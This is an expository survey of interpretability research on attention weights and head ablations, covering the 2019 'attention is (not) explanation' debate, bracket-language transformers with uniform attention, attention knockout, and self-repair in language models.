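Most of the models in these papers were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a running summary from one word to the next. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly used a type called a BiLSTM, which reads in both directions, so the vector at each word can hold information about the whole text. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight and averages the word vectors using those weights, and a final layer makes the prediction from the average. Each text therefore has one row of weights instead of a matrix for every head.

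Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared attention with the gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input) and leave-one-out (how much the output changes when the word is deleted). To compare how the measures ranked words, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, its τ with the gradient was only about 0.1. The gradient and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, typically by more than 0.2.

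When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ with the gradient rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. Much of the disagreement therefore probably arose because a BiLSTM mixes information across words. A weight on the position of "waste" applies to a vector that also contains information from the other words, as happens in a transformer's residual stream. Jain and Wallace also concede that τ includes every word, even the many that hardly matter, and that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a definitive measure of importance.

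Their second test changed the weights while keeping the word vectors fixed. First they shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. Then they searched for an adversarial pattern, which is a set of weights as different as possible from the original that changes the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and 0.69 when they put weight on entirely different tokens. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69.

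In one negative review, the model put a heavy weight on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time", and gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. An adversarial pattern moved the weight to "was", and the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of 0.006. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis.

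Adversarial patterns are easy to find in a yes-or-no classifier because the attention weights affect its output only through a single number, the weighted total of the words' scores. In an invented example, the final layer converts the vectors at "what", "a" and "waste" into scores of −5, −1 and −5. "What" scores as low as "waste" because the recurrent network has spread the negative signal from "waste" to nearby words. Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give a total of −4.6, and so do weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so both predict a positive review with probability 0.01. The film reviews averaged 179 words. At that length, 177 weights can vary while the other two adjust to keep the sum of the weights at one and the total score unchanged.

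#### Erasing the most heavily weighted items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked whether the items with the largest attention weights are the ones the model's decision depends on. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the decision changed. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes, and the main models applied their final attention layer to whole sentences.

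Erasing the top-weighted sentence usually had more effect than erasing a random one. On 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, the decision changed only when the top-weighted sentence was erased, and the reverse was much rarer. But on 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the decision, partly because the texts were redundant. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

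Serrano and Smith then erased items one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranked items by importance, erasing them in order of attention should have changed the decision after few erasures. In every model whose encoder mixes information between words, the texts where erasing by gradient changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where erasing by attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Decisions also took more erasures to change when the encoder spread information further. Models with a recurrent encoder often kept their decision until most of the weighted items were gone. Models that mixed only neighbouring words changed sooner, and models with no mixing changed soonest. In the models with no mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

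#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the adversarial patterns. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without any model that would produce them. They also had not measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, so nobody could tell how unusual a given difference was.

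Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models with uniform attention and found that, on two news datasets, they did almost as well as models with learned attention. They concluded that neither dataset could be used to test whether learned attention explains anything. They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights hardly changed between models on short film reviews, but varied a lot on hospital notes for patients without diabetes. It is therefore less impressive, on those notes, to find adversarial weights that differ greatly from the original ones.

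Their main experiment trained a whole model to be the adversary. Its training objective rewarded predictions close to the original model's and attention far from it:

$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

Training minimises this quantity, and a larger λ pushes the two patterns further apart. A model trained this way has to produce its unusual weights using a single rule that works for every text.

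Finally, they tested whether the attention weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation, with its attention fixed to weights taken from another model. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
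|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent model, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Trained adversary | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Adversary's distance from learned attention (maximum 0.69) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Simple network with uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network with the learned weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
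| Simple network with an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversaries matched the original models' performance with clearly different attention. For comparison, models trained only to copy the original predictions, with λ at zero, had attention at a distance of 0.04 to 0.10 from the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore confirmed a weaker version of Jain and Wallace's finding. Very different patterns can support the same predictions, but a model that has to produce them consistently can't move as far from the original attention as weights chosen separately for each text.

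The learned weights also helped the simple network on all four datasets. The adversarial weights helped on only two, and on the reviews the network did worse with them than with uniform weights. The adversaries in the last row came from a higher λ than those in the third and fourth rows, so they were further from the original. On diabetes, the higher λ had also lowered the adversary's own F1 to 0.690. On long reviews, the more distant adversary still scored 0.905, but its weights lowered the simple network's score to 0.700.

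This is good evidence that learned weights pick out words that matter for the task, but weaker evidence about how the recurrent model reached its predictions, because the simple network is a different model. The weights could identify the relevant words very well even if the recurrent model had already spread the information from those words to every position.

### What an alternative pattern proves

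Finding another pattern that produces the same output shows that the output does not determine the pattern, but the trained model's output may still depend on its pattern. The sums 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both equal 5, but changing the 2 to a 7 changes the first sum. Similarly, the model in the film-review example would have given a different answer if its attention weight had moved to a word with a positive score. An adversarial search does not reveal such changes because it keeps only those that preserve the output.

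To test whether a model depends on its attention pattern, researchers need to try changes that weren't chosen for having little effect on the output. Jain and Wallace came closer to this by shuffling the attention weights at random. For many texts, the shuffles had little effect, which shows that the prediction depended little on which word received which weight. This result applies to the models and texts they tested, with the word vectors held fixed.

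Experiments with trained adversaries and uniform models test something different, because retraining lets the rest of the network adapt. They show that good performance on a task doesn't require a particular attention pattern. A model trained with uniform attention can do well even if making attention uniform in an already trained model would ruin its performance.

#### From recurrent networks to transformers

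The numbers from 2019 do not carry over to transformers. A transformer has many heads in many layers, and its residual stream lets information bypass any one head or layer. Serrano and Smith did not test multi-head attention or self-attention (in which every token gets its own row of weights), and warned that these might behave differently.

If an attention head's values have 64 entries and it attends to 100 tokens, a new set of weights must satisfy 64 equations to keep the output exactly the same, plus one more to sum to one. With 100 weights, that leaves at least 35 independent ways to change them. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so small enough changes also keep every weight positive. The head's queries and keys might be unable to produce the altered weights, but someone who saw only the values and the output could not work out which weights had produced that output.

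Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, reject earlier formal arguments that attention weights in transformers are irrelevant to explanation. They propose isolating the part of the attention matrix that affects the output, and report that it is causally relevant in tasks that depend on context. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the 2019 dispute, which had rested mainly on experiments, although there are proofs for one narrow task.

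### Balancing brackets

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a later closing bracket of the same type and the pairs nest properly. For example, "[()]" is balanced, but "([)]" is not. The set of balanced strings over a given number of bracket types is called a Dyck language. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In "[()]", the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 1, 0.

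With one type of bracket, a string is balanced if its depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. With several types, depth alone isn't enough, because the unbalanced string "([)]" has the same depths as the balanced string "[()]". The usual algorithm keeps a stack, which is a list of the brackets that are still open. It adds each opening bracket to the end and removes the last entry when the matching closing bracket arrives. Only the last entry determines which closing bracket may come next.

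This suggests that in a transformer that predicts the next bracket, a head should attend to the most recent bracket that is still open. Earlier researchers had found heads with roughly this stack-like pattern, and others had shown how to build one by hand. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model needs such a pattern. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one component at a time, such as a single attention pattern or weight matrix.

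#### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues analyse two-layer transformers, assuming that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. This strong restriction makes their conclusion harder to reach, since a less restricted first layer would only allow more solutions.

A matched pair such as "()" makes no difference to what may follow it, so its two brackets should cancel out in the second layer. Let $o$ be the first-layer output for an opening bracket and $c$ the output for its partner. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the outputs for any two closing brackets that might be the last token so far, and therefore supply the query. The balance condition is

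$$(o - c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q \,(r - r') = 0.$$

Because the values of an opening bracket and its partner are fixed, their contributions can cancel for every closing bracket's query only if the gap between their scores stays the same. Suppose that one query gives the pair scores of 2 and 1, and another gives scores of 5 and 4. The gap is 1 in both cases, so after the exponential the first bracket has 2.72 times the weight of the second. If the second bracket's value points in the opposite direction and is 2.72 times as long, their contributions cancel for both queries.

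The proof that the condition is necessary follows the pumping lemma, a standard argument about formal languages in which one repeats part of a string without changing whether the string belongs to the language.

1. Take a text that ends in a closing bracket and still has a bracket open. Let $v$ be the sum that the second layer's attention computes at the last position, before dividing by the total weight.
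2. Insert the same matched pair β times. Each copy adds the same vector $u$, so the sum becomes $v + \beta u$. The correct prediction does not change.
3. The model then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a fixed length. If $u$ is not zero, the result gets closer and closer to the direction of $u$ as β grows, and whatever $v$ contributed fades away.
4. But $v$ contains the information about which bracket is still open, and the correct prediction depends on it. A model that is right at every length must therefore have $u = 0$.
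5. If $u = 0$, the pair's two weighted values cancel exactly. The ratio of the two weights then depends only on the lengths of the values, not on the query, which is the balance condition.

The proof of necessity assumes that no bracket's value vanishes when layer normalisation subtracts the mean. Wen and colleagues also prove that the condition is sufficient when the first-layer outputs are linearly independent and a six-layer feed-forward network follows the attention. Their architecture applies normalisation before adding the attention output to the residual stream. With the order they give for standard GPT models, similar balance conditions remain necessary but no longer guarantee perfect predictions on texts of unlimited length.

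A second theorem covers models that are nearly right on texts of a fixed length. In these models, the net effect of a matched pair must be small, and the bound on it tightens in proportion to the length. But the theorem applies only if the model's error is very small. With two bracket types and even odds of opening or closing, the permitted error shrinks by a factor of 16 for every bracket added. A trained model with 97% accuracy is far from meeting this requirement, so for ordinary models the evidence comes from the experiments.

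#### Uniform attention is enough

The balance condition constrains how a head treats the two brackets of a pair, but it doesn't require the head to attend to the last open bracket. Setting all queries and keys to zero makes every score zero, which meets the condition and gives every token the same weight. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers can generate a Dyck language at any length. The transformer needs no information about position beyond the rule that tokens can't attend to later ones. It also needs a special token at the start, because otherwise a text and the same text written twice would give identical averages. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to uniform, which reached more than 99% accuracy.

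A simplified example with one type of bracket shows how this can work. Each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. In layer one, uniform attention gives every position the average of the values so far, and the feed-forward part sets a flag to 1 wherever that average is negative. In layer two, uniform attention averages the flags. The results for "())(" are as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
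|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Value | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average in layer one | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Flag | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of flags in layer two | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The last average in layer one is 0, so the string has as many opening as closing brackets. The last average in layer two is above 0, so at least one closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match, and the string is unbalanced. For "()()" the layer-one averages are 1, 0, 1/3 and 0, no position is flagged, and both final averages are 0, so the string is balanced.

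This model checks nesting correctly, but its attention maps don't show the check. Both heads have equal weights in every row for both "())(" and "()()". The information needed to check nesting is in the values and the threshold. Setting either head's output to zero would break the check, but flattening its attention pattern would have no effect because it is already flat.

A count of open brackets is not enough when there are several bracket types. In Wen and colleagues' construction, the values of matched brackets cancel, and each remaining open bracket adds a vector in a direction reserved for its type and depth. The feed-forward network computes the type of the deepest open bracket from the sum of these vectors.

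#### Looking at one weight matrix

Wen and colleagues prove that a single weight matrix can be just as uninformative as an attention pattern, even though a model's weights stay the same for every text. They start from any transformer with *L* layers, the target, and a larger one with 4*L* layers and random weights between −1 and 1. With high probability, one can turn the larger network into a close approximation of the target just by setting some of its weights to zero. Half of the larger network's layers reproduce the target, and the other half pass their input on almost unchanged.

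The pass-through layers can be anywhere in the network. So for any single matrix in the large network and any two target functions, there are two ways to delete weights that leave that matrix the same in both resulting networks but make them approximate different targets. Someone who saw only that matrix could not tell which target the network approximates.

The theorem assumes that the inputs and the target's weight matrices are bounded and that the large network is wider than the target. The proof also adds an adjustable bypass around each layer normalisation. The theorem establishes that such networks exist but doesn't show that training produces them. It also doesn't limit what a researcher could learn from all the matrices together. Wen and colleagues state that their results are compatible with working out the full circuit of a particular model.

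### Do trained models use these other solutions?

Wen and colleagues tested whether training favours the stack-like solution over the alternatives. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, on balanced strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models predicted the final closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time, but most did not have stack-like attention patterns.

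Attention variation is the sum of the squared differences between two attention patterns' weights. Across models trained from 40 random starting points, second-layer patterns on the string "]](((())))" had an average attention variation of 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it. Pairs of patterns made of random weights averaged 2.85, so equally accurate models differed from one another almost as much as random patterns do.

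Variation can be much higher than 2.85. Random weights tend to be spread out, which limits how far apart two random patterns can be. If two heads each put all their weight on one token in every row, and it was never the same token, their variation on a string of this length would be around 30. A value near 2.85 therefore doesn't mean that the patterns are random. In further tests with a slightly different architecture, the second-layer patterns varied by 7 to 9, well above a random baseline of 3.33, while most first-layer patterns were almost the same in every model.

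The variation also depends on the architecture. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer's output to one simple code for type and depth, the average variation fell from 2.20 to 0.24. They suggest that the tighter structure steers training towards similar solutions. A researcher claiming that a task produces a characteristic pattern therefore has to name the architecture and show results from several seeds.

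The models were similarly accurate on short strings but differed on longer ones. Wen and colleagues tested models with the fixed first layer on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, and those that violated the balance condition more tended to be less accurate. The violation would not have been visible in an attention map, because calculating it requires the value vectors as well as the scores.

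They then added a regulariser, which penalised the model during training if its output changed when a balanced block such as "(())" was put in front of a string. The penalty reduced the balance violation and improved accuracy on the long strings. This doesn't establish that better-balanced attention caused the improvement, because the penalty acts on the model's output and so directly trains it to ignore balanced material, which is most of what long strings require. In a second version of the experiment, where strings could end before all brackets had closed, the violation no longer predicted accuracy on long strings, but the penalty still helped.

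### Missing patterns and idle patterns

If a researcher looks for a head like 5.3, which attends to the subject before the verb, and finds none in a new model, the model may still have another method for finding the subject. The adverb's vector might already carry the subject's number, as in the example with "often", so that a later head needs to attend only to the adverb. Or several heads with broad patterns might each carry part of the information, with values that cancel for every noun except the subject. The failed search shows only that the model doesn't use the expected pattern, so the researcher has to test the model's behaviour to show that it lacks the ability.

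The opposite mistake is to find a tidy pattern and assume that the model uses it. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, which it did with more than 96% accuracy. In one layer the head attended to closing brackets, and in another to brackets of particular types. Both patterns look like steps in parsing, but copying requires no parsing, because the residual stream already carries each bracket to the position where the model outputs it. Wen and colleagues infer from the task that these patterns are uninformative. Showing that the heads don't contribute to the output would require an ablation.

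Whether heads with readable patterns tend to matter more than other heads seems to depend on how researchers measure importance. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier study that disabled heads one at a time and found that the most important heads mostly lacked readable patterns. Another study removed heads gradually while the rest of the network adapted, and most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions. But after so much retraining, those heads may no longer do what they did in the original model.

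Even when ablation confirms that a model uses its attention pattern, that mechanism may be only one of several circuits that can do the task. This variety is a complication, but it could be useful for prediction, because patterns can help to tell models apart only if they differ. Li and colleagues tested in a large population of bracket classifiers whether such differences predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

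## Ablating heads and flattening patterns

In the 2019 shuffling experiments, researchers changed a trained classifier's attention weights and recorded the effect on its output. They have more options with a transformer head, because they can alter its attention pattern, its values or its entire output. Papers often use "ablation" for all three, although each helps researchers answer a different question.

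### What each intervention tests

Head 5.3 normally averages its three values to (1.995, 0.580) on the input "The dogs often". The positive first entry pushes the model towards "bark". Suppose "dog" has the same key as "dogs" but the opposite value, (−3, 0), and that half of the test sentences have plural subjects and half have singular subjects. The table shows what reaches the head's output matrix under each intervention.

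| Intervention at "often" | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.995, 0.580) | |
| Zero the output | (0, 0) | Does the model need anything this head writes? |
| Use the head's mean output over all sentences | (0, 0.580) | Does the model need what the head writes about this sentence in particular? |
| Use the head's output from "The dog often" | (−1.995, 0.580) | Does the output carry what differs between the two sentences? |
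| Flatten the pattern | (1, 1) | Does it matter how the head divides its weight? |
| Block the connection from "often" to "dogs" | (0, 1.731) | Does the head need to read from this position? |
| Change "dogs" to "dog" but freeze the old pattern | (−1.995, 0.580) | Does the difference reach the output through the values? |

Zeroing a head's output, averaging it or swapping in one from elsewhere replaces the whole output, which depends on the values as well as the pattern. None of these interventions can therefore show that the pattern matters. If all three values were (3, 0), any set of weights would give (3, 0). Zeroing the head would remove a strong push towards the plural, but flattening its pattern would change nothing. Likewise, each head in the bracket model with uniform attention is essential even though its pattern is flat.

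Only flattening, blocking and freezing test a head's choice of position separately from the information it copies. To freeze a pattern, the researcher runs the model on a changed sentence but makes the head use the attention weights it computed for the original one. In the example, the head writes −1.995 whether or not its pattern is frozen, so the subject's grammatical number passes through the values alone. If the output changed only when the pattern was free to change, that information would pass through the choice of position instead.

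The names of these methods vary between papers. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), for example, uses "mean-ablation" for flattening a pattern, a term that elsewhere means replacing a head's output with its average. Readers therefore have to check what the researchers replaced and what they replaced it with.

#### Blocking single connections

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for blocking connections called attention knockout. To stop position *r* from reading position *c*, the method sets the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax. The pair's weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one, which makes the head read more from the other positions. In the example, blocking "dogs" raises the weight on "often" from 0.245 to 0.731.

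Geva and colleagues tested two GPT models, each on about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They stopped the last position from attending to chosen tokens in every head across a window of neighbouring layers, nine in the 48-layer model and five in the 28-layer one. Blocking the subject's tokens ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position therefore draws on the relation ("is owned by") before the subject.

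Because the knockout covers all heads at once, it shows where information is transferred but not which head transfers it. It also tests only direct transfer, so information about the subject could still reach the last position through a token in between.

A knockout needs controls, since blocking any connection disturbs the model. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) ran such controls on Laya, a model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. Laya puts a marker token in front of each option and reads the option's score there. When the researchers paired the names with the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version still chose the option with the right name in 66.9% of 320 cases. Blocking the connections from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 cut this to 16.2%, while accuracy on the original options only fell from 90.3% to 90.0%.

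Six other kinds of connection served as controls, including those from the markers to the question and to the other options. Blocking them in windows of the same size never changed the rate by more than 5.9 points, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the drop of about 50 points. However, the data were synthetic, and all the versions tested share one architecture.

### One ablation from start to finish

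Huang's copying experiment on GPT-2 small shows that a single ablation result depends on many decisions. It zero-ablates the heads, so it tests what they write, not their attention patterns.

#### Where to put the hook

Researchers usually intervene with a hook, a function that intercepts a value while the model runs. GPT-2's code joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one long vector, in which each head has its own stretch, and multiplies it by a single output matrix. After the multiplication, every entry can contain contributions from all 12 heads.

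Suppose a layer has two heads that produce the numbers 2 and 3, and the output matrix returns their sum and difference, (5, −1). Zeroing the first head before the matrix gives (3, −3). If a hook instead zeroes the first entry of the matrix's output, the result is (0, −1), which is not what the layer would produce with only the first head removed or only the second.

Huang found this mistake in existing code and measured its effect on the results. Across GPT-2's 144 heads, the effects measured with the misplaced hook had a correlation of only 0.057 with those measured with the correct one, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001, and the two lists again had no head in common.

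A misplaced hook is easy to miss because it still produces plausible numbers and a ranking. Huang's code runs tests before the experiment to catch this error. They check that the hook zeroes only the chosen head's entries and that removing the hook restores the model's original output exactly.

#### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic examples, which were sums such as 7 + 12. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it could not have shown any damage on arithmetic. On copying, it could show a large effect, but not a drop in the right word's probability that still left that word ranked first.

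Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can fall in both situations. It averaged −0.83 nats (units of the natural logarithm) on copying, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.44, and −7.44 nats on arithmetic, or about 0.0006. A drop of 0.412 nats, the average effect of the five chosen heads, would lower a probability of 0.44 to 0.29. The right word could easily remain the most probable at 0.29, and accuracy would then stay the same.

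#### Choosing heads and controls

Huang split the data into two halves of 100 copying examples each and ranked all 144 heads on each half. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so chance in the choice of examples had little effect on which heads made the top five.

Heads drawn at random from the whole model are a weak comparison on their own, because three of the five chosen heads are in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. Later layers build on the output of early ones, so ablating early heads might do more damage whatever their function. Huang's layer-matched control therefore replaced each chosen head with another from the same layer, without repeating a head or using any of the chosen five. The damage from ablating these sets averaged 0.051 nats, against 0.029 for fully random sets and 0.412 for the chosen heads.

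None of the 1,000 draws of either kind matched the chosen set, so counting that set as one more draw gives a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Huang had already ablated each head on its own and could resample the stored results, so the controls needed no extra runs of the model. For the same reason, they don't show what happens when all five heads are ablated together.

The final comparison tested whether the heads matter for copying in particular. Ablating them hurt copying by 0.139 nats more than it hurt arithmetic, where the damage was still about 0.27 nats. For random sets of heads, the difference averaged 0.011 nats but varied widely, so the p-value was 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to reporting a larger rerun with 500 examples per task, in which the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

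On DistilGPT2, the same procedure did find specificity, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001), so the conclusion depends on the model. Arithmetic is also a limited control, because a model that never gets a sum right has no arithmetic skill to lose. A fall in log-probability on arithmetic therefore indicates general disruption, and a task the model can do would be a more informative control.

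Huang's paper is a single-author case study of two small, closely related models. It uses one data split and one control task, and it includes no out-of-distribution inputs. Its procedure is more valuable than its findings about these heads.

### Large weights with small effects

After measuring each component's effect by ablation, a researcher can check whether the components with the largest weights also have the largest effects. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, did this for block attention residuals, a newer kind of attention. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to the residual stream at full strength. A model with block attention residuals instead computes softmax weights over earlier states of the network and feeds each attention or feed-forward layer their weighted average. To save memory, it groups layers into blocks and keeps one summary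 per block.

These weights run over earlier layers at one position, rather than over tokens as a head's attention pattern does. They also determine a layer's whole input, while a head only adds to a residual stream that continues past it.

Javadov tested a model with 28 layers and 600 million parameters on 200 small look-up problems, each with four possible answers. The model got 54% right, against 25% for guessing. He divided the sources into four groups, set one group's attention weights to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, which is the same arithmetic as an attention knockout. He measured the effect by how much the log-probability of the right answer fell.

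| Source | Weight, attention layers | Cost | Weight, feed-forward layers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial token vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Latest completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward layers, the current block received well over twice as much weight as the initial token vectors, but removing the token vectors harmed performance five times as much as removing the current block. The latest completed block received nearly a tenth of the weight in both kinds of layer, but removing it made almost no difference.

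Averaging may exaggerate the mismatch. Almost all of the 6.38 came from the first third of the layers, where fewer sources are available and the weight on the token vectors could be well above its average of 0.228. Javadov also took the weights from the last token of correctly answered problems, but averaged the effects of removal over all 200 problems. Removing a source with a weight of 0.603 also multiplies the other weights by 2.5, so the measured effect reflects that change as well as the missing source.

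Agreement between weight and effect can also be uninformative. Javadov loaded an ordinary transformer into the same code and used a fixed formula for the weights, so they were the same for every text and were not learned in training. The current block received the most weight, 0.84 on average, and removing it did by far the most damage.

Khan and colleagues found that attention weights over tokens were correlated with the effects of interventions across windows of layers, but not across individual heads. In 13 windows of four layers each, blocking attention from the markers to their own option's name tended to have a larger effect where the markers put more weight on that name, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The windows overlap, so they provide fewer than 13 independent observations. Across all 448 heads, the correlation between a head's weight on the name and the effect of ablating that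 head was 0.01.

However, the two figures come from different interventions. For the windows, the researchers blocked the connection to the name. For the heads, they replaced a head's whole output with its mean, which removes everything the head contributes, whether or not it relates to names. This difference could explain part of the gap between 0.73 and 0.01. Settling the matter would require blocking the connection in one head at a time.

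### When an ablation hides a real role

Suppose head 5.3 adds 2 to the logit for "bark" (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). If a researcher ablates the head and the logit falls by only 0.6, later components must have made up the other 1.4. Researchers call this self-repair. Because of it, a small ablation effect doesn't show that a head contributes little in the intact model.

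*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts about facts. It compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred word. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit, with every other component held fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond.

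For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation might also break later components that depend on the layer. In two examples, removing one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred word's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

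McGrath and colleagues found that a model compensated for ablated layers even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout taught networks to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so their figures don't show how much a model compensates for a single missing head.

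#### Backups and counterweights

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another and tracked how the remaining heads responded. As more heads were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly, and the heads that normally suppress copied words lost almost all of their suppression. Cutting only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not produce the backup response, so losing that direct input alone does not trigger it.

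Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair is already present in the intact model. For example, a later component might always oppose a signal, lowering the logit by 0.4 when the signal is at full strength. Removing the signal restores that 0.4 because the component has nothing left to oppose, which can look like the component compensating for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights.

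Researchers changed the signal gradually to distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on after damage. A backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion throughout. They tested four language models on judging whether statements were true, a task where one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Of 81 later components that those neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those were counterweights.

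The evidence comes from one task, and mainly from single neurons and similar small units. The researchers also picked the components because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so the proportions don't describe networks in general. The distinction still affects how to read a small ablation effect. If a counterweight is always active, the small total effect fairly measures how much the output depends on the head. But if a backup switches on only after damage, the ablation understates the head's contribution in normal operation.

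#### Checking for self-repair

The basic check is to compare the head's direct and total effects, as McGrath and colleagues did. If the total effect is smaller, the researcher can measure every later component's direct effect before and after the ablation to see which ones changed, and then ablate those along with the head. If the joint ablation causes a much larger drop than the separate ablations added together, that is evidence that the components compensate for one another.

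This check works poorly for early heads, which mostly act through later components and have almost no direct effect on the output. Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, so it could reveal little about them. Another option is to measure the damage at several depths, as *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) did in a study of ambiguous words. In a model with 410 million parameters, ablating the target heads did more damage than ablating baseline heads when measured in the first twelve layers, but the difference had largely disappeared by the final layers.

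A route can also stay hidden because a stronger one overrides it. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned Laya on examples with shuffled names, after which it followed a misplaced name in only 11.2% of cases. Blocking the connections to the names lowered this to 4.7%, which makes those connections look unimportant. But blocking the connections to the descriptions instead raised the rate to between 56% and 58% in models trained this way. The markers were still receiving information from the names, but information from the descriptions had been overriding it.

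Before looking for any of these explanations, a researcher should confirm that the intervention changed the model's internal vectors, as Kendiukhov did for his null results in single-cell models.

### When an ablation creates a false role

An ablation can also do damage that is unrelated to the head's function. Later layers learned to process the range of values that the head normally produces, and a value outside that range may disrupt them. The drop in performance then looks like evidence that the head is important.

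Zero is often such a value. Ahmad and colleagues express every replacement as a dose. For a true statement and its false counterpart, let *m* be the midpoint of a neuron's two normal values, and let Δ be its value on the counterpart minus its value on the current statement. Replacing the neuron's value with *v* then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The normal value has a dose of 1, the counterpart's value has a dose of −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither answer, has a dose of 0. Suppose the neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0) / (−4) = −2, which is further from normal than the counterpart's value. If the two values are 5 and 4, setting it to zero gives a dose of −9. Setting the neuron to zero is therefore a different intervention for different pairs of sentences.

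Replacing a head's output with its average, or with its output on another sentence, can also mislead. If a head writes about +2 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones, its mean output is about 0, a value it may never produce. An output from another sentence is one the head can produce, but it may conflict with the rest of the current sentence, and it adds misleading information as well as removing the right information. The effect also depends on which sentence is used. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found that the effects varied considerably between them.

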